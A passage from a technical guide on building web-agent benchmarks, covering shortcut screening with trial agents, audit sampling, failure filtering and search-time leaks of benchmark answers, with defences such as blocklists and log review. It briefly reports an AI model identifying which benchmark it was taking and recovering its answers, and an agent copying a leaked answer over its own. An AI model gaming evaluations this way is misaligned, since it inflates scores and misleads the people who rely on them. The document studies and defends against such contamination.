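| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

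The agent needed almost the same number of calls on DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K, but the answer appeared about 12 rounds earlier on DeepResearch-9K. Accuracy doesn't show this difference either, because the agent solved only half of the DeepResearch-9K questions, which makes them seem much harder than DeepDive's.

One possible explanation is that every column except accuracy covers only successful runs. If half of a set's questions have shortcuts and the other half are too hard for the agent, its successes will all be quick, and the averages will cover only the easy half. Deng and colleagues partly address this by also counting the calls in failed runs, which averaged 169.5 on FORT and 135.2 on REDSearcher. A builder can also search failed runs for the gold answer. If it appears on a page in round 2 and the agent overlooks it, the question still has a shortcut that a more attentive agent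 could use.

The results also depend on the agent. On the same OpenSeeker questions, answers appeared at round 2.5 with one agent and 9.3 with the other. FORT had the most calls and the latest answers with both agents, so the comparison between sets is more reliable than any single figure. A cut-off such as "reject if the answer appears before round 5" would mean something different for each agent. Before choosing a cut-off, a builder should run the trial agent on some questions with known shortcuts and some without.

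A training experiment provides further evidence that trajectory length isn't the only thing that matters. Deng and colleagues trained the same model on 3,000 trajectories from the six open-source sets and, separately, on 3,000 from FORT. Both sets averaged 100 calls per trajectory. The model scored 60.7% on BrowseComp after the open-source training and 63.9% after the FORT training. The answers appeared later in the FORT trajectories, at round 18.9 on average instead of 10.7, though the two sets may also have differed in subject and style.

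### How much repair achieves

FORT runs an agent on every draft and repairs the draft if the agent needs fewer than 30 retrieval calls. It also repairs drafts that the agent can't solve, because they may be too vague. Each draft is repaired at most once, and then the agent runs again. Repair resolved 70% of the shortcut-prone drafts, and the agent solved 40% of the previously unsolved ones.

| Drafts | Retrieval calls | Round of first appearance | Model named it first |
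|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-prone, before repair | 28.7 | 5.4 | 15.7% |
| Shortcut-prone, after repair | 55.6 | 12.1 | 12.4% |
| Initially unsolved, after repair | 87.2 | 21.2 | 1.7% |

The number of calls for shortcut-prone drafts nearly doubled, but some of that increase would probably have happened without any repair. Agents' runs vary, and a draft can fall below 30 calls because the agent got lucky. A second run on the unchanged draft would then tend to be longer. Deng and colleagues don't report rerunning unchanged drafts, so the size of this effect is unknown. The share of runs in which the model named the answer first fell by only about three percentage points. This makes sense, since a model can still recall a famous answer after the clues change. Choosing a new subject is often the better remedy.

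Preventing shortcuts while writing the questions seems to matter more. Deng and colleagues removed six of FORT's controls one after another and ran an agent on 3,000 questions from each version. The controls were loops of related facts that hide names, obscure subjects, derived facts, varied sources, generic clues and fuzzing. The researchers also removed some controls individually.

| Version of FORT | Accuracy | Retrieval calls | Round of first appearance | Model named it first |
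|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without obscure subjects | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
| Without fuzzing | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |
| Without any of the six | 92.0% | 30.7 | 4.5 | 26.1% |

Accuracy may have risen partly because the questions became clearer, not just because they gained shortcuts. The model also named the answer earlier, which is more specific evidence of shortcuts. The share of runs in which the model named the answer first barely changed when one control was missing but doubled when all six were. One control may compensate for the absence of another, so that an obscure subject still protects a question whose wording is too revealing. The three controls that Deng and colleagues didn't test individually may also account for part of the increase.

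FORT produces training data, so its value for benchmarks is an inference. Training sets and benchmarks have the same shortcuts because agents search the same web in the same way. But a training set can contain more bad questions and still be useful, and FORT's final set contains only trajectories in which the agent succeeded. A benchmark needs some questions that current agents can't solve, and its designers have to establish those answers without relying on an agent's success.

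### One draft from test to decision

The revised lighthouse question asks which of Tobias Renn's lighthouses lost its keeper in the same year that the nearest railway station closed. Suppose it has passed the earlier checks and the author runs a trial agent on it four times. In every run, the agent names the answer only after retrieving a page that contains it.

| Run | Answer | Retrieval calls | First appearance | What the trajectory shows |
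|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 38 | Round 2 | The agent finds the table of Renn's lighthouses, then looks up each station |
| 2 | Right | 9 | Round 2 | A railway club's page says that the keeper left in the year the station closed |
| 3 | Right | 44 | Round 3 | The agent takes the same route as in run 1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 51 | Round 3 | The agent picks a lighthouse whose station lost its passenger trains that year but kept its freight |

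The three successful runs average 30.3 calls, so a rule that compared this average with FORT's threshold of 30 would accept the draft. But the trajectories show two faults in the draft. In run 2, the agent found a direct answer page that the author's searches had missed, and in run 4 it found a second lighthouse that fits one reasonable meaning of "closed". The early appearance of the answer is not a fault, because the table names all of Renn's lighthouses without singling out the right one.

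The author replaces the station with the nearest village school, which has a single closing date. They check the other lighthouses for the same coincidence and search for pages that mention both the school and the keeper. In four more runs, the agent gives the right answer three times, after 36, 47 and 52 calls, and runs out of budget without answering once. The agent never finds a page that combines the two facts. Two reviewers confirm the answer, and the author keeps the question.

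More generally, the results lead to these decisions:

| Result of the runs | Decision |
|---|---|
| Right answers by long routes, and no other answer that fits | Keep the draft |
| A short route in any run | Repair the draft and repeat the runs |
| The model names the answer before any page does | Change the subject or the route, unless it was a random guess |
| A different answer that fits every clue | Narrow a clue and review the answer again |
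| No right answers | Have a person trace the evidence before deciding |
| The same fault after two repairs | Reject the draft |

The limit of two repairs is a judgement about how much effort to spend on a question. In *K-BrowseComp*, the question-writing system could revise each question up to three times. Of the 100 questions it accepted, 55 passed in their first version, 32 in their second, 10 in their third and 3 in their fourth.

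Running the agent several times matters because its route may vary. If it takes a shortcut in a quarter of its runs, there is a 75% chance that a single run won't reveal the shortcut and a 32% chance that none of four runs will. The repaired lighthouse question could still have such a shortcut.

### What a sample can show

Reading several trajectories for every question may be too much work for a large benchmark, so a builder may audit a random sample instead. Suppose reviewers examine 50 finished questions thoroughly and find no shortcuts. If a share *p* of all the questions have shortcuts, the chance of this result is

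(1 − *p*)^50

The chance of finding no shortcuts in a sample of 50 questions falls to 5% when *p*, the share of questions with shortcuts, is 5.8%. A clean sample of 50 therefore can't rule out a shortcut rate of about 6%, which is more than 25 questions in a benchmark of 500. The table gives the highest rate compatible with each result, using the same 5% standard.

| Questions audited | None with a shortcut | One with a shortcut | Three with a shortcut |
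|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

These limits assume that the reviewers notice every shortcut in the sample. If they notice only two thirds of them, finding none in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.7%.

The same reasoning applies to audits of other faults. Deng and colleagues had three annotators check 150 FORT questions, 50 from each of three groups, and compared the repaired questions with their original drafts. The annotators didn't know which group a question came from or whether it had been repaired.

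| Group | Version | Answer correct | Sources support it | Only one answer | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without repair | Final | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shortcut-prone | Before repair | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Shortcut-prone | After repair | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Initially unsolved | Before repair | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Initially unsolved | After repair | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

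Each group has 50 questions, so one question is two percentage points. The 94% in the first row means three questions had a second answer, but with a sample this small, the true share of such questions could be almost 15%. Repairing shortcuts seems to have made three more questions ambiguous, though a difference that small could be chance. The improvement among the initially unsolved drafts is larger, from 36 questions with a single answer to 45.

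### Filtering on failure

Many builders use a trial agent more crudely, keeping a question only if the agent fails it. Wei and colleagues had the people who wrote BrowseComp's questions confirm that existing models couldn't solve them. The machine-written part of *K-BrowseComp* includes only questions that both GPT-5.4-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash failed. This filter removes questions that the models solve by a shortcut, but it also removes questions that they solve by a long and legitimate route.

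Like closed-book screening, keeping only the drafts that a trial agent fails favours questions with wrong gold answers. It also favours ambiguous ones, because an agent that finds a second valid answer appears to fail. The audit by Deng and colleagues suggests that this bias can be large. Before repair, 4% of the shortcut-prone drafts had more than one answer, compared with 28% of those the agent couldn't solve. If an agent solved 60 of 100 drafts and these rates applied, keeping only the 40 failures would raise the share with more than one answer from about 14% to 28%. The real figure could be higher or lower, since the audit included only unsolved drafts that became solvable after repair.

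*Bathys* (2026), a report on a search agent, lists errors in BrowseComp's gold answers, several of which are misspellings. One question has the actor Rishi Kapoor as its gold answer, but the actor Matthew Modine also fits the clues. An agent that answered Modine would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass a test that required agents to fail.

K-BrowseComp rejects a draft question if a model given the source page can't recover the answer. This catches gold answers that the page doesn't support, but misses other valid answers that appear elsewhere. For EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues had six models attempt each question three times, and discarded the question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts gave the same wrong answer. A second valid answer would be marked wrong, but it would have to appear in at least 15 attempts to trigger this rule, so the rule would miss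 one that appeared in half of them.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses a stricter procedure. Four models with search tools attempt each question eight times, and people check every different answer against all the clues. The builders remove the question if any of these answers fits. This takes much more human work, but it means people check even an answer that appears only once.

Filtering on failure is also unfair to the models that do the filtering. Suppose two equally good models each solve 250 of 500 drafts, with 200 in common. If the builder drops every draft the first model solved, 250 questions remain. The first model would score zero on them, assuming its results don't change between runs, while the second would solve 50 and score 20%. K-BrowseComp therefore gives no score for GPT-5.4-mini on its machine-written questions.

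Leaving out the filtering model doesn't fully solve the problem, because related models may fail on the same questions. GPT-5.5 scored 45.67% on K-BrowseComp's human-written questions but 26.00% on the machine-written ones, while the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B rose from 12.00% to 15.00%. GPT-5.5's score may have dropped because it resembles GPT-5.4-mini, the filtering model, but the machine-written questions also cover different subjects, so we can't tell the cause from these scores.

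EvoBrowseComp's difficulty filter is milder, since it drops a question only if all six models answer it correctly. Most of these models also appear in the results. They had all solved every dropped question, whereas a model outside the filter might have failed some. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6, which were not used in the filtering, have the two highest English scores. Opus 4.6 scores 2.8 points higher than Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the models that were used. The filter may have widened that gap slightly, but measuring its effect would require scores on the dropped questions.

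A builder can avoid much of this by judging a draft by the agent's route instead of its result. A builder should keep a question if the agent answers it correctly after a long search with no shortcut, because this shows that someone other than the author can find the answer. The builder rejects or repairs only the drafts whose trajectories reveal a fault. The trial agent still loses some easy points, because the shortcuts it found are removed while those that only other agents would find stay in the benchmark. Using two trial agents from different developers reduces this bias, and leaving both out of the published ranking prevents it from affecting their own scores.

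## Keeping published answers out of the agent's search results

A question can pass every check before release and gain a shortcut soon afterwards. Suppose the repaired version of the lighthouse question, with the village school, is published in a benchmark. Someone uploads the questions and gold answers to a dataset-sharing site. A paper about a new agent includes the question and its answer in an appendix, and a blogger explains how the agent solved it. An agent that pastes the question into a search engine may now find any of these pages and copy the answer.

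Search-time contamination happens when an agent retrieves a page that contains the benchmark's own questions or answers. The benchmark author's search for direct answer pages can't catch these leaks, because the pages don't exist until after release. A closed-book test can't catch them either, because the model finds the answer instead of remembering it, so whoever runs the benchmark has to look for leaks each time they test an agent.

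### Searching the logs

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) looked for leaks in the logs of three agents from the search company Perplexity. The agents answered three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, with graduate-level science questions. Developers often report scores on these sets with search turned on, although none of them is a web-agent benchmark.

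A program checked the URL of every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if a URL contained both "huggingface" (a dataset-sharing site) and a form of the benchmark's name, such as "hle" or "gpqa".

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The paper's headline figure of roughly 3% therefore fits HLE best. The check is crude and can err in both directions. It would count a Hugging Face page of sports data as a leak, because "athlete" contains the letters "hle". It would also miss copies of HLE on other sites, or on Hugging Face under another name.

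In some logs, the agent almost certainly copied a published answer. In one HLE run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the benchmark, and gave that one instead. The official copy of HLE on Hugging Face is open only to users who request access. The leaks came from copies that other people had uploaded without that restriction.

### The effect of blocking one site

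Han and colleagues then reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is fairly strong evidence that the leaks had helped, because both runs used the same questions.

The workshop abstract of *Search-Time Data Contamination* also mentions a difference of up to 20% on HLE. That figure compares two different sets of questions. Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the questions for which it had retrieved a copy of HLE than on the rest, and some of that gap could exist because those questions were easier.

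Comparing accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions can miss the effect of leaks. On GPQA, the agents were no more accurate on the flagged questions than on the others, yet Sonar Deep Research did worse on the flagged questions when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face.

Blocking one site may also leave other leaks in place. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, so later pages seem to have helped. Some of those pages may have discussed the benchmark, while others may just have contained useful new information. The date filter relied on page metadata, which is often incomplete.

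### Three kinds of leak

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched for leaks on a much wider range of sites. They used 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks and ran most of their tests on Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full logs they could read. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

- In a *metadata leak*, the search results include an address that suggests the benchmark or a site that hosts exam questions.
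- In a *question-context leak*, a retrieved page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer.
- In an *explicit answer leak*, a retrieved page contains both the question and its gold answer.

A program finds metadata leaks by matching addresses against a list of patterns. For question-context leaks, it finds the longest run of text that the page and the question share, and calculates

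overlap = length of the longest shared run / length of the question

A language model then checks whether the page also gives the answer. It flags the page only if long stretches of the original question appear with the gold answer, so a similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count. On 160 questions that people had also checked, the model found 83.3% of the answer leaks and had no false positives.

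The metadata category is too broad to show much. Its patterns include the words "test" and "question", so the address of a page about blood tests could match. Between 30% and 74% of the questions in each benchmark had a metadata leak, but far fewer had an answer leak:

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Questions with an answer leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 7.7% |
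| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 2025 | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 0.9% |

MedQA is the oldest of the six and has one of the lower rates, so age alone doesn't explain them. Many exam-preparation sites republish MedMCQA's questions, which come from Indian medical entrance exams.

Finding an explicit answer usually changed what the agent did next. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found a leaked answer, and 79% of the time one step later. Part of this rise is unrelated to the leak, because the study counted steps where the agent had no answer yet as wrong. Finding only the wording of the question had no consistent effect.

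The abstract puts the inflation at up to 4%. The paper doesn't show where this figure comes from, but it matches the difference in the HLE results, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those without a metadata leak. These scores again cover different sets of questions. Only three of the 149 questions had an answer leak, and three questions are worth 2 points, so copied answers can explain at most half of the difference.

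Leak rates also depend on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Step Deep Research for nine, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. Valyu may have had no leaks because it uses curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. When Wang and colleagues gave Valyu questions written from PubMed abstracts, it had leaks on more than half of them.

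### What a leak adds to the score

The share of questions with a leak says little by itself, because the agent might have answered many of them correctly anyway. The effect on the whole score is

inflation = share of questions with a leak × fall in accuracy on those questions when the leak is gone

According to the corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check in March 2026 flagged 11 of the 1,266 BrowseComp problems in a run where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In two cases, the model had worked out which benchmark it was taking and recovered the answers, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats as part of a wider pattern.

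If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been 85.94%. It took this harsher approach with the best single-agent run, marking three flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The model might have solved some of those three without the leaks.

A rerun can also overstate the effect of leaks. A model that solves about 87% of problems would, on average, fail one or two of any 11 it tried again, even if the leaks had made no difference, so some of the three lost answers may be due to chance.

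| Test | Questions with a leak | Estimated effect on those questions | Effect on the whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar agents on HLE | 3.4% | 15 points | 0.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, several agents | 0.9% | 27 points | 0.24 points |
| Tongyi Deep Research on MedMCQA | 24.3% | 10 points | 2.4 points |

The first row is based on the assumption that the 15% fall is in percentage points and applies to HLE. The last row is the least certain because it compares questions whose answers leaked with those whose answers didn't.

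Inflating a score by a quarter of a point rarely matters, but it does when ranking the leading models on BrowseComp. OpenAI's table put Claude Opus 5 only 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. If one developer removes leaked answers and another doesn't, a gap that small is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Blocking pages and reviewing runs

A blocklist stops an agent from reaching pages that are known to contain answers. Anthropic publishes the one it used for HLE, which has 27 patterns. Some block whole sites, including Hugging Face and several homework sites, while others block single items, such as a paper, a post on X or a discussion on Hacker News. The list applies to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. If it covered only the tool that opens pages, the agent could still read a leaked answer in a search snippet.

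Blocklists take few resources to run, but they only block leaks that someone has already found. They can also remove legitimate sources. One pattern blocks any address that contains "last-exam", which would include a student's page of advice on preparing for a last exam. Blocking all of Hugging Face would make a question about one of its datasets unanswerable. Before using a list, a benchmark builder should check that it doesn't block any page in the evidence for the gold answers.

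Log review catches copies that aren't on the list. For HLE, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and people then checked the ones it flagged. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. An improved check later found three leaks this review had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Having a model read everything can be expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on their language-model judge, compared with $384 on running Tongyi Deep Research. A text search is much cheaper and can narrow down what the judge has to read. It will miss translations and paraphrases, but it should work especially well on heavily fuzzed questions, because nobody else is likely to describe a politician or a film in the same odd words.

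A reasonable procedure for each run is:

1. Block the known copies in both the search tool and the page-opening tool.
2. Search every retrieved snippet and page for long runs of the question's text and for the benchmark's name.
3. Have a model read the matches, and a person confirm the ones it flags.
4. Block the newly found pages and rerun every affected question, several times if the budget allows.
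5. Record the score before and after the correction.

The reruns should include questions that the agent got wrong despite a leak. If the builder reruns only the questions that the agent got right, chance can lower the score but never raise it.

### Keeping the answers off the web

A builder can also make the answers harder to publish. One common measure is a canary string, a unique piece of text in the dataset's files that lets developers find the benchmark and exclude it from training data. It works only if every copy includes it, and Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA whose uploaders had removed it.

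Requiring users to request access has the same weakness, because anyone with access can upload the data again. Encrypting the answers keeps them out of ordinary search results and adds only one step for each user. But Han and colleagues warn that more capable agents may get past simple gating or encryption. They also asked for several copies of HLE to be removed or gated. Such requests are worth making, but they have to continue for as long as the benchmark is in use.

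It is safer for the organisers to keep the gold answers private and grade each agent's responses themselves. This takes continuing work and prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Other researchers found the mistakes in BrowseComp's answers because they could read those answers. Private answers can still leak if someone publishes logs of successful runs.

A compromise is to publish some questions and keep the rest private. A large gap between an agent's scores on the two parts would suggest contamination. But with 300 questions in each part and scores around 50%, the gap would have to be about 8 points to stand out from chance. That is much larger than any of the effects estimated above, so a split like this can't replace log review.

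To avoid causing leaks themselves, authors should also exclude from the scored set any example question that their paper prints with its answer.

Refreshing the questions, as LiveNewsBench plans to do every quarter, makes copies of the old ones useless to the agent. The new questions have no copies on the web at first, but the builder has to repeat the screening for each new set.

### Searching a fixed collection

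The most thorough defence is to replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues did this for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. To build the collection, they gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. People then checked the evidence and searched for anything missing.

Of the 1,266 questions, 830 remained after screening. The model failed to supply evidence for 124, the researchers couldn't download all the pages for another 137, and human checking removed 175 more. The checking took 14 students over 400 hours, or about half an hour for each remaining question.

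The collection also needed misleading documents, since an agent could otherwise find the evidence too easily. Chen and colleagues had a model split each question into about seven simpler ones, then collected up to 100 Google results for each simpler question. The final collection has 100,195 documents. Given all the evidence for each question directly, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly, so the collection contains the evidence needed to answer nearly all of the questions.

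A fixed collection keeps out every page published later, including copies of the benchmark and pages that directly answer its questions. The builder still has to search the collection for copies that were there from the start, but only once. A fixed collection does not prevent a model from answering from memory. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without any documents.

Scores also depend heavily on the program that searches the collection. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a program that matches words and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. Both programs gave the agent only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Two teams comparing models on the same collection therefore also need to use the same search program and reading tools.

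This control makes the test less realistic. The collection contains only text, so it can't test whether an agent can use interactive pages. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on o3 to find the first evidence may favour pages that o3 finds easily.

| Defence | What it stops | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sites | Known copies | New copies and unlisted sites | Losing legitimate pages |
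| Log review and reruns | Leaks that a reviewer recognises | Paraphrases and translations | Reviewing every run and repeating some questions |
| Encrypted or gated answers | Easy copying and ordinary searches | Copies uploaded by people with access | An extra step for every user |
| Private answers | Most copies of the answers | Leaks through published logs | Central grading and less outside checking |
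| Refreshed questions | Copies of old questions | Copies of the new ones | Repeated writing and screening |
| Fixed collection | All later pages | Copies already in the collection | Building it, losing questions and losing realism |

A benchmark that is already public and runs on the live web needs at least blocking and log review. A fixed collection is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while a live-web test with private or recent questions gives better evidence of how agents will perform in use.

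### What a score report should disclose

A reader can't judge a score without knowing how the agent searched and what happened to any leaked answers. A report should include:

- the dates of the run, and the version of the benchmark;
- the search tool, the tools for reading pages, and the document collection if there was one;
- the number of agents that worked together, and the limit on tokens or tool calls;
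- the full blocklist, and which tools it applied to;
- the method of checking for leaks, and how many questions it flagged;
- whether flagged questions were rerun or counted as wrong, with the score before and after;
- the model's closed-book score on the same questions.

The conditions of a run can affect the score more than leaks do. In the Opus 4.6 card, using several agents instead of one raised the BrowseComp score by 2.8 points, more than ten times the effect of correcting for leaks. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million also helped noticeably on the hardest problems. According to the card, Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent set-up, so the other single-agent scores may still include leaks.

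For an invented benchmark of 500 questions, the part about leaks could be this short: "We blocked 14 sites in both tools. A text search and a human review found leaks for six questions, all of which the agent had answered correctly. When we blocked the pages with leaks and reran those questions, the agent solved four, and the score fell from 71.2% to 70.8%."

Full logs would let outsiders repeat the check, and Han and colleagues recommend releasing them for open-source agents. But logs contain questions and often answers, so publishing them can cause another leak. Han and colleagues published their own logs on Hugging Face, at an address that doesn't name any of the three benchmarks, so their program wouldn't flag it. It would be safer to publish the addresses of the retrieved pages and the numbers of the flagged questions, and to give the full logs only to reviewers who agree not to repost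 them.
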